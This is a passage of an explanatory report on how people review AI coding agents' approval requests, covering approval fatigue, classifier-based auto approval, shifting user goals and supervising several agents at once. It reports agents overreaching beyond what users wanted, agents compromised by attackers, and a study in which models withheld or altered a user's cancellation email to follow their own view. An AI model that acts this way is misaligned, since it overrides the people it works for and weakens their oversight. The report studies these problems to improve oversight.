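In August 2026, Anthropic reported its own large test of this kind, which used a dangerous command instead of a false claim. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

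The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester's review to auto mode would therefore have stopped only six more commands.

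The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Researchers call this decline in scrutiny "approval fatigue". Fatigue is only part of the problem, because even early in a session testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

### How far to trust the trial

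The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, because nothing they cared about could break and they may have assumed the study's designers had made every action safe. But the planted command made the test easier, because it was clearly dangerous and probably had little to do with the task.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is a difference between groups of testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised how many prompts came before the command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest.

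The trial also didn't count harmless commands that were wrongly blocked, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It also let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

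Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. No independent group appears to have repeated the trial. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting the next day, found it believable that people click through prompts but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the commands. The announcement also reported that none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode, a result Willison wanted independently confirmed. Auto mode can have contributed little to that result, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against the latest models without it.

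Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. An AI model graded the harm, and people who use auto mode may do different work from those who don't, so this comparison adds only a little support.

The gap in the trial is so wide that none of these flaws is likely to reverse it. But the 13.6 per cent figure is a much less certain guide to how people treat requests that affect their own files.

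### Careful developers do it too

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven types of action, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools.

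Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. The figure was 70 per cent for developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 per cent for those who didn't, and this gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who notice such problems may also be more honest about their own habits, so the gap doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless.

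For four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve without reading. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Scrutiny may also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the earliest and latest tenths. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

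However, the agents may have improved, which would make approving more of their work reasonable. Reviewers also usually have less to say when they approve, which weakens the drop in comments as evidence that they stopped reading. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up on the same data, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found that the remaining comments were as specific and as varied in vocabulary as before. This makes it less likely that most reviewers had stopped reading.

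### When danger is rare

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. It had earlier reported 93 per cent. Neither figure alone is evidence that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests if one in a thousand were harmful.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they look at plans more closely, which may well be true, but plans also contain more to disagree with. Someone may reject a good plan because they have thought of a better one, while a command that runs the tests can rarely be improved. In the framework's terms, a user who rejects a plan is often still designing. The planted command is better evidence of inattention because the correct response to it was known.

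In studies where bad requests were common, people blocked far more of them.

| Study | Bad requests per person | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, across four screens | 6 of 12 | 45–76% |
| Yan, people who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1 in a whole session | 14% |

Rarity may not be the reason, since the participants, screens and actions all differed, but the pattern fits much older research. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* cites findings that people become less alert during sustained monitoring and that repeated false alarms make them respond less to a real one (the cry-wolf effect). Nearly every approval request is a false alarm in this sense, because the software pauses when there is no danger.

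According to Wu and colleagues, research on security warnings and permission prompts had already shown before coding agents existed that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, and that displaying a request doesn't ensure they understand it.

### What the dimensions explain

Several cognitive dimensions help to explain why scrutiny is low from the start, although applying them to this question is original analysis.

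Error-proneness is the dimension that most clearly explains why reviewers approve without reading. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Reading the command doesn't reveal what that code does, so reviewers have little reason to read it closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives this example, examined 290 incident reports. In 31 of them, the prompt had shown a command without showing its effect on the user's files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session.

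Diffuseness is an unusual problem here because a single prompt is too terse, often just one line of raw text, while a whole session is too wordy. The reviewer has to get through dozens of these lines to find the one that matters. Adding an explanation to every prompt would fix the terseness but give the reviewer even more to read.

Consistency normally helps users because they can apply what they learn in one place to another. On an approval screen, it also lets them learn where the "yes" button is and that pressing it has always been fine. A harmless test and a destructive command appear in the same box with the same buttons. The designer could make dangerous requests look different, but the software would first have to recognise them, and then it could often block them itself.

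None of these dimensions explains why people got worse while the screen stayed the same. A prompt has the same wording, layout and hidden links the fiftieth time as the first, so an analyst who scores its structure will give it the same score both times. The change is well described as a shift in the reviewer's activity, from trying to understand each proposal to only adding one more "yes" to a series. An analyst can use the framework to work out what each activity needs from the screen, but it doesn't explain what moves a person from one activity to the other, or after how many requests.

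### More friction or fewer requests?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Within a session, agents produce more material than a person can follow and repeatedly ask for approval, so people stop paying attention. Over a longer period, people who leave the work to agents lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. The point about skills comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

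Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will favour agents whose proposals are easy to skim and accept.

They propose several kinds of remedy:

- Friction: reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what their approval assumes.
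- Planted errors: the organisation inserts known mistakes and gives reviewers who miss them a break, another task or more training.
- Monitoring: software tracks whether people spend less time on reviews or disagree less often. The paper acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance.
- Schedules and practice: reviewers take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
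- Incentives: the reviewer is someone who doesn't benefit from approving, and has no output target to meet.
- Fewer decisions: the agent works within set limits and submits related actions together, while software checks whatever doesn't need human judgement.

The last item shows that Mitchell and colleagues are not simply asking for more human review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes the case for fewer requests more directly, with a simulated reviewer who tires. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

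*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *n* is the number of requests answered so far and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, half of the dangers at the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan ran this model on 125 actions. Sending all of them to the reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through, while sending the riskiest 64 per cent let 42 per cent through. An attacker can also exploit fatigue by burying a malicious action among harmless ones.

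Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that no people took part. Anthropic's trial supports that assumption, but not Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches every danger. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session. If fewer requests, breaks or rotation only kept reviewers fresh, they would still miss about five in six dangers.

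Besides preventing fatigue, fewer requests could help reviewers catch dangerous actions, because these would make up a larger share of the requests that remain. The closest test is Yan's group with automated review, who saw ten requests, seven of them overreach. They blocked slightly less of the overreach than people who answered all 18 requests. The difference may be chance, and 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone, but there is no sign that the larger share helped.

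The evidence for friction is better, though it covers only unfamiliar alerts. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. They noticed a risk in 8.6 per cent of cases when the screen carried a static disclaimer and in 25 per cent when an alert interrupted them. The alert worked best where checking was easy. It raised the rate from 9.8 to 50 per cent in a search task but only from 9.3 to 15 per cent in an email task. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing the alert, because they took it as a sign that the system was protecting them.

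If an alert appeared before every action, reviewers would soon treat it like any other prompt, so these gains might not last to the fiftieth alert. Friction therefore seems most useful before a few serious actions, and only when the screen also makes the facts easy to check.

Planted errors may be the most useful of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues list, because they measure whether reviewers catch bad requests, which an approval rate can't. Anthropic's trial in effect gave each tester one planted error. A company could run the same test on its own staff, as long as approving the fake request had no effect. The test would also make bad requests more frequent, which might keep people more alert, though nobody appears to have tested this on approval screens.

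### Handing the decision to software

Neither adding friction nor sending fewer requests has brought reviewers' block rate close to auto mode's 89 per cent, and vendors are already replacing prompts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Automatic approval inside a sandbox also cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Wang and colleagues.

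Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the decision, and removes tool output because it may contain planted instructions. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass rechecks what was flagged. The second pass cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

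In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user may ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) without wanting it to overwrite the project's history. The user can judge this better than any classifier, if they read the approval request.

Software can also miss harm that the command doesn't reveal. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, and in one of their two examples that file makes it delete the source code. A classifier can miss this hidden dependency as easily as a person can.

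The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox first and gives an AI reviewer a short report of what happened. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. On tasks with harm hidden in the code, Caper let 7.8 per cent end in damage, compared with at least 35.3 per cent for six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the test doesn't measure Anthropic's own version. Caper wrongly blocked 1 per cent of matching harmless tasks. It switches off the network during the trial run, so it can detect an attempt to send data but not how an outside service would respond.

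These results favour letting software decide routine requests, ideally after observing their effects, but people still have to decide some. Claude Code returns to manual approval after auto mode has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Bainbridge's irony applies in both cases, because the request arrives when the agent is in trouble or the stakes are high, and the person answering it may not have read a command all day. No published study appears to have measured how well people judge such requests.

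## What if the reviewer's goals change during the work?

Even an alert reviewer can make a poor decision if the instruction they are checking against no longer describes what they want. It is mostly wrong to object that the cognitive dimensions can't handle such a case because they assume stable goals, but a narrower version of the objection holds.

### What the analyst decides in advance

The framework's activities already include exploratory design, in which people discover the final product as they work, and Blackwell and Green call it the most demanding. They also avoid detailed task analysis because it takes a long time, needs specialist experience and, they think, misses the "labile nature of everyday activities".

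Chris Roast's later formal version of premature commitment, which Blackwell and Green summarise, defines it as having to satisfy a secondary goal before the primary one. The analyst therefore has to know both goals, which the ordinary five-step method doesn't require.

In the ordinary method, the analyst chooses an activity before judging the dimensions. The analyst can examine several activities, but no step involves considering whether a person will switch between them mid-task. The framework can therefore handle changing goals if the analyst expected the user to be designing. With an approval screen, the analyst is more likely to expect the user to be checking, since the user has supposedly finished explaining what they want.

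### Wanting something else after seeing the result

In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people use a browser agent for three tasks at once and then for one task of their own. Seven changed their request after seeing partial or complete results. Some added dishes to a food order once they saw the menu, and others wanted a different format. When a restaurant's website had technical problems, one participant asked for a table comparing several vendors instead.

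Some people lowered their standards. One task was to find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and the agent returned five of the six. A participant noticed but called the result "probably good enough". A reviewer who insisted on all six would have rejected it. The researchers had to adjust their definition of a correct result to follow participants' changes. When someone changed the plan after the agent's final answer, the researchers scored the two versions separately.

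Many of the participants' requests would suit someone who is still designing. Three wanted to see how a revised plan differed from the old one, which calls for juxtaposability. Four wanted to go back to a particular step, change it and continue from there, which would lower viscosity. Four wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent stopped for approval, instead of just accepting or rejecting its proposal.

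The aquarium task shows how noticing an agent's assumption can lead a reviewer to add a requirement. Besides estimating the youth price, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching when the agent made it. Both then asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them to either participant. The agent seems to have assumed whatever the website made easiest. The aquarium's site required visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently treated the family as non-residents. A children's museum listed all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently treated the family as residents there.

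A Washington resident presumably wanted the resident price all along and just hadn't mentioned it. But the aquarium's prices also varied by date, and three participants wanted three different calculations, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. They may well have had no preference until they saw that the prices varied. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of tools for creating things with AI, distinguishes among preferences people haven't yet formed, details they have left open, and decisions they have made but failed to communicate. An agent can settle an open detail by asking a question, but people can't tell it about a preference they haven't formed.

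*AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel agents, calls some of these preferences "triggered". For example, a traveller may realise they need checked luggage only when the agent shows them a fare that includes it. The strongest of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met all of a simulated user's preferences less than 30 per cent of the time, and triggered preferences were among the hardest to meet. Newer models may do better, but they still have to show people something before people can react to it. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) likewise assumes that users can ask only for what they have already thought of. Someone who wants a poem about an animal might read one about a dog and realise they want the poem to be about a pet. A reviewer who sees a single proposal can discover only the preferences it brings up.

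### Criteria that form during grading

Researchers had already seen this problem in people who grade the output of language models. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners, most of whom were checking how well a model had extracted names from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the output, but they developed those criteria through grading. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift".

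Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two of them first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but later required only that most be proper nouns. The software made such changes difficult, because anyone who wanted to add a criterion while grading had to finish the process and start a new one. In the framework's terms, this is both premature commitment and viscosity.

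One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. A history of approvals could also include some given only for consistency, which adds to Salerno and colleagues' doubts about treating repeated approvals as permission.

Nine people are enough to identify criteria drift but not to show how common it is. Its cause is also unclear. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), participants added criteria about formatting and readability after seeing the outputs. The paper raises the question of whether their standards had really changed or they were just reacting to those outputs. A reviewer who settles for less may have learned what is achievable or got used to what the agent produces.

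*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tests more directly whether people's judgements stay stable. In the study, 63 researchers rated seven research ideas on each of two occasions, typically about three weeks apart, without being told that one idea would appear both times. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance (95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Individual ratings were so noisy that one person's score would have had to move by about 4.4 points to count confidently as a real change. The weight people gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria did not change significantly.

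These results look at least as much like inconsistency as drift, despite the title. A reviewer who refused an action last month and approves the same one today may not have changed their goal. But most approval requests are easier to judge than research ideas, so reviewers may judge them more consistently.

Some evidence also suggests that people like tools designed for changing criteria. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) tested a workflow in which people refine a model's instructions and a growing set of test cases together. Although these are only opinions, 13 of the 16 participants agreed that it helped them adapt the system to their own criteria, compared with 4 for a simpler tool, and 12 agreed that it clarified their policy decisions, compared with 6.

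### Switching back and forth

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of people switching between activities. The researchers followed 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for solutions by repeatedly rewriting a program. In three months the mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments. They alternated between working out what an experiment should look for, which the researchers call intentmaking, and interpreting what it had found. They often started an exploratory run, watched it and restarted a modified version. One mathematician found it easier to see what the system guessed and then correct it than to think everything through beforehand.

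In the framework's terms, they were switching between exploratory design and exploratory understanding. They liked how easily they could set up an experiment, and they made good use of the charts and pictures of results. But one of their main complaints was that they had dozens of slightly different experiments and couldn't easily tell which change had led to which result. One asked for a tree of modifications and a better way to restore earlier versions. An analyst who examined the set-up screen under one profile and the results screen under the other could have missed this problem, because it concerned the connection between the two.

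Google DeepMind studied its own tool, and open problems in mathematics are an extreme case of not knowing what to ask for. But *DuetUI* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an early study of people working with agents. All 12 participants stated their goals in stages and changed them after seeing results.

On an approval screen, a new goal can also undermine decisions the reviewer has already made. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between adding, revising and retracting a requirement. The consequences for approvals are this report's own analysis. In the archive example, suppose the reviewer has already approved moving 25 reports that are more than two years old.

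| Change | Effect on approvals |
|---|---|
| Adds "but leave the auditors' reports" | Someone has to check the 25 moves for auditors' reports |
| Revises "two years" to "five years" | Someone has to move back the reports that are two to five years old |
| Retracts the request to archive reports | Pending requests should disappear, and the reviewer must decide whether to reverse the 25 moves |

Each approval depends on the instruction that was in force when the reviewer gave it. If the screen doesn't record that instruction, the link is a hidden dependency, and reviewers have to remember which decisions to reopen when their goals change.

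Agents also have trouble with late changes. Zou and colleagues interrupted six models from 2025 partway through 165 web tasks. When the interruption added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55 per cent of the tasks. They mainly compared the interrupted agents with agents that never received the update, which doesn't separate failures caused by the interruption from those caused by the difficulty of the tasks. Because the simulated users always ended up wanting exactly what the original task had specified, the experiment tested how agents handle late information more than how they handle a changing goal.

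### One screen, two verdicts

Suppose the aquarium agent then requests approval to buy annual passes. The screen shows the original instruction, a list of ticked requirements, one proposed purchase and two buttons. Whether this screen is good depends on the reviewer's activity.

| Feature | Reviewer with a settled instruction | Reviewer still forming the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | Provides a standard to check against | May be out of date |
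| Ticked requirements | Save time if the ticks are correct | Make an incomplete list look finished |
| One proposed purchase | Leaves less to read | Hides the resident price and other passes |
| "Allow" and "Deny" | Cover the answers needed | Offer no way to request a different purchase |

This comparison is original analysis, but it points to a limit of Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Participants judged requests against fixed instructions, so the experiment couldn't show how the linked screen would work for someone whose instructions were still changing.

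An approval request can itself change the reviewer's goal. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another test of agents, includes users who want to confirm a purchase if the price has gone up. When the agent asks, they may request a different product instead of approving or rejecting the purchase.

Changing the screen to suit one reviewer can make it worse for another. Showing several passes side by side helps someone who is still choosing but gives everyone else more to read. Letting reviewers edit the instruction on the approval screen is riskier, because a hurried reviewer could delete a few words to permit an action the agent proposed and the instruction had forbidden.

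### Whose goal is it?

An agent may also replace the reviewer's goal with its own. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six models help a simulated founder prepare to take a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of the 90 responses carried out this decision. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one announcing a pause, a delay or a plan to resume later.

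Yang then tested whether people would act on such a substitution. In an experiment, 360 participants each imagined investing in a start-up and used an AI assistant, whose replies were scripted, to write a letter supporting it. They later decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Sixty participants received a letter that suspended the arrangement instead of cancelling it, and 45 of them sent it.

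Eleven of those 45 still said that they wanted to cancel, so what they sent contradicted their own goal. The other 34 are harder to interpret, because some may have decided that a suspension was better and others may have gone along with the text in front of them. A log of approvals would look the same for all 45. No real money was at stake, so people may have read less carefully than usual.

*How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) proposes showing which criteria an agent applied and whether the user or the agent chose them. Users could then revise the criteria after reading the results. The aquarium screen could show "Not a Washington resident (assumed by the agent)". This would expose a hidden assumption, but it wouldn't protect someone from an agent that argues openly for its own preference.

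The user's latest request shouldn't always take priority. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. A standing rule can work like that first instruction if people write it to restrain themselves later.

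Other people's goals matter too. Suppose a company has to keep its contracts for seven years, and an employee who is tidying the shared folder sincerely decides that the old ones are clutter. The employee has changed their mind but has no authority to change the company's rule. A colleague who still uses one of the files may not know about the request. An analyst could call the rule a hidden dependency if the screen doesn't show it, but none of the dimensions covers who may set a goal or set it aside.

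### Analysing a screen under several profiles

An analyst could repair part of the method by judging each approval screen under at least two profiles, one for checking actions against a settled instruction and one for working out what the instruction should be. The analyst would also record when reviewers switch between these activities. Likely signs of a switch are editing the instruction, adding a new requirement when rejecting an action, and asking to see alternatives. The software could number each version of the instruction and store the current number with every approval. When the instruction changes, the software could list the earlier approvals that might need another look.

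No published study appears to have tried this on approval screens. It would also require software to keep the user's goal in a form that people can inspect and revise. *How Systems Treat Intent* finds that systems rarely do so.

The repair would miss some switches. The participant who settled for five recipes out of six could have clicked "Allow", and the approval would have looked ordinary, or perhaps careless, in the log. The repair could also count inconsistent answers as changes of goal. Asking reviewers before each decision whether their goal has changed would catch more switches, but it would add another prompt for them to click through.

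A list of profiles also cannot settle which one the screen should favour when they conflict. For actions that nobody can undo, it seems safest to separate changing the instruction from approving the action. A reviewer who changes the instruction would then have to wait for a new proposal before approving anything. This adds a step only when the goal has changed, and it prevents anyone from rewriting the instruction and approving the action with the same click.

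## What changes when one person reviews many agents?

A reviewer who is waiting for one agent can use the time to answer another. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in Microsoft's research organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once. On average, they did 45 per cent of their coding this way and 49 per cent with a single agent. Most ran two to four agents at a time, usually to avoid sitting idle while one agent worked.

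The cognitive dimensions are harder to apply when one person reviews many agents. In most of Blackwell and Green's examples, one person uses one device at their own pace. A half-written program, for example, doesn't change while its author takes a phone call.

With several agents, the order of requests depends on when each agent needs something, so two more may arrive while the reviewer is halfway through reading a proposal. Delay also holds up work, since a blocked agent does nothing until someone answers. The people Long and colleagues interviewed sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting on a question nobody had noticed.

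They also lost track of what each agent was doing. One "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" when returning to an earlier window, and half the group kept text files of decisions and results as reminders. The agents' changes could also overlap, and one developer found that reconciling them took longer than doing the tasks one after another. To avoid this, 11 of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output.

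### How many agents can one person keep working?

Robotics researchers took up this question more than twenty years ago. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. They began with the share of a person's time that a single robot takes up. If a robot runs unattended for a time *N* and then needs attention for a time *R*, its share is

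*R* / (*N* + *R*)

A robot that takes up a tenth of someone's time leaves room for nine more, so fan-out is the reciprocal:

fan-out = (*N* + *R*) / *R*

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues later used a robot's tolerance of neglect to judge how much its autonomy and interface free a person for other work, including managing more robots.

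This report's own analysis applies the formula to approval screens. Suppose each agent works for 360 seconds between requests and the reviewer needs 33 seconds to answer, about the median with Hossain and colleagues' linked screen. Each agent then takes up 33 of every 393 seconds of the reviewer's time, and fan-out is about 11.9. But a reviewer who has just been reading another agent's work has to recall what this one is doing. If that takes 60 seconds, each review lasts 93 seconds and fan-out falls to 453/93, or about 4.9. Each agent is idle during its review, so at most 3.9 agents are working at any moment.

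When reviewers take longer to recover context than to judge a request, a screen that speeds up judgement helps less than one that speeds up recovery. Cutting judgement time from 33 seconds to 16 would raise fan-out, the number of agents one person can handle, from 4.9 to 5.7, while cutting recovery time from 60 seconds to 30 would raise it to 6.7.

Fan-out measures how many agents stay busy, regardless of whether the reviewer's decisions are good. Someone who approves every request after two seconds, without recovering any context, has a fan-out of 181. Olsen and Goodrich treat effectiveness at the task as a separate measure, and they warn that a designer can lengthen a robot's unattended time by slowing it down. A slower AI model would raise fan-out in the same way.

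The following year, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea with simulated robots that searched mazes. In one competition, eight people each had 18 robots, which came in three levels of intelligence but had identical controls. Olsen and Wood couldn't time people's mental work, so they calculated the effort per robot by dividing the time a robot stayed active after a command by the average number of active robots. If the equation was right, the effort would be the same for all three types. It stayed between 2.8 and 3.1, while fan-out rose from 1.5 for the simplest robots to 5.1 for the most intelligent.

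The equation held less well in another test, where Olsen and Wood slowed down one type of robot so that people could keep more of them going. As fan-out rose from 1.6 to 4.4, effort per robot rose from about 2.5 to 3.5, which they attribute to the extra monitoring and switching. If the same is true of agents, a fan-out calculated from the review time for one agent will be too high when a person reviews five.

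### When several requests arrive together

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that the formula leaves out waiting. People can switch quickly between hard problems but solve only one at a time, so when two vehicles need help together, one has to wait. If *W* is the waiting time, their revised formula is

fan-out = *N* / (*R* + *W*) + 1

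With no waiting, this gives the same result as the original.

How long a request waits depends on the number of agents and on how irregular their requests are. If four agents each worked for exactly 360 seconds and each review took exactly 93, they could take turns without a queue, because the four reviews would take 372 seconds of a 453-second cycle. Real agents are less regular, so the table below uses a standard queueing model, devised for one mechanic who looks after several machines. It keeps those times as averages but assumes that both vary at random, with exponential distributions.

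| Agents | Time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before a review begins | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 19 s | 1.5 |
| 3 | 56% | 44 s | 2.2 |
| 4 | 70% | 77 s | 2.7 |
| 5 | 81% | 119 s | 3.1 |
| 8 | 97% | 311 s | 3.8 |

With four agents, the average wait of 77 seconds lowers the revised fan-out from 4.9 to 3.1. Going from five agents to eight adds less than one working agent, and with eight the average request waits more than five minutes. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, a level the reviewer in this example reaches with four agents.

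The table still assumes that the reviewer notices every request immediately. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones on missions against air defences. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to adjust the plans as conditions changed. Drones lost far more time to problems the operators hadn't noticed than to queues. Unnoticed problems made up 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones.

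Cummings and Mitchell report that including these waits lowered the predicted number of drones per person by 36 to 67 per cent in the harder sessions, depending on how much help the software gave. The 36 per cent drop came with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators struggled most with a version that highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed what the drones needed at the time. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is uncertain, but a tool that helps reviewers plan their workload can evidently also distract them.

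### Which request should come first?

A reviewer with several requests waiting has to choose the order in which to answer them. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, illustrate this choice with two Codex agents that have each stopped to ask a question. One has to total each day's sales for a report and needs to know in which time zone the day begins and ends. The other is programming a checkout page and needs to know whether a customer may use a coupon and a loyalty discount together.

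Their mathematical model divides time into periods. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the missing information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and carry on while it waits. If a search succeeds before the person answers, the agent withdraws the question. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. Every search, interruption and answer has a cost, and each unfinished task adds a cost per period, called its weight. The aim is to minimise the expected total cost.

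Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because the information may not be in the records at all. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the records contain it, and each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if they do. The first search then has a 30 per cent chance of success, but after two failures the third has only a 14 per cent chance.

The best order is simple when no search can still succeed and no blocked agent has other work to do. The person should then answer the questions in descending order of weight, which is the loss from each period of delay. Suppose one task loses 4 units per period and another loses 1, and the person is available half the time, so that each answer takes two periods on average. Answering the heavier one first gives an average total loss of 4 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 12 units, while the reverse order gives 1 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 18.

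Outside this case, no score calculated for each task separately can always give the right order. Wang, Liu and Wang prove this with three tasks whose agents have no other work and a person who is always available. Each agent needs only one search to find out whether the records contain its answer. Task A has weight 4 and a 75 per cent chance of finding its answer there. Task B has weight 1 and a 10 per cent chance. Task C has weight 0.5, and only the person can answer it.

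| Questions waiting | Expected cost, answering A first | Expected cost, answering B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B, the person should start with A, the urgent one. When C is added, the person does better to answer B first while A's agent searches, even though A and B haven't changed. The search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C.

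Wang, Liu and Wang propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07 per cent above the lowest possible and 18 to 31 per cent below that of three common rules for deciding when to ask.

The model covers questions rather than approvals, but an ordinary approval request resembles task C, since an agent can't find permission in old records. If the waiting agents have nothing else to do, answering in order of weight is a reasonable starting point. But the model assumes that every answer takes the same time, while some approvals take much longer than others. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly, and its weights measure how much harm a delay does rather than how dangerous the action is. A reviewer who follows them could leave a risky deletion that isn't urgent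 until last, when approval fatigue may have set in.

Another result suggests that a "decide later" button, which would let an agent do other work while a request is pending, could add to the reviewer's load. An agent with useful work left can be better off asking sooner, because the answer may arrive while it is busy. In one of the model's examples, the probability that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent when the agent has one more unit of such work.

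### Does a better overview give more control?

Long and colleagues built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to help with the problems their interviewees described. Its planning screen shows which tasks depend on one another and which would edit the same file. A logger records and summarises each agent's work. A dashboard has a card for each task, and the card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer. The developer then opens that agent's window to reply.

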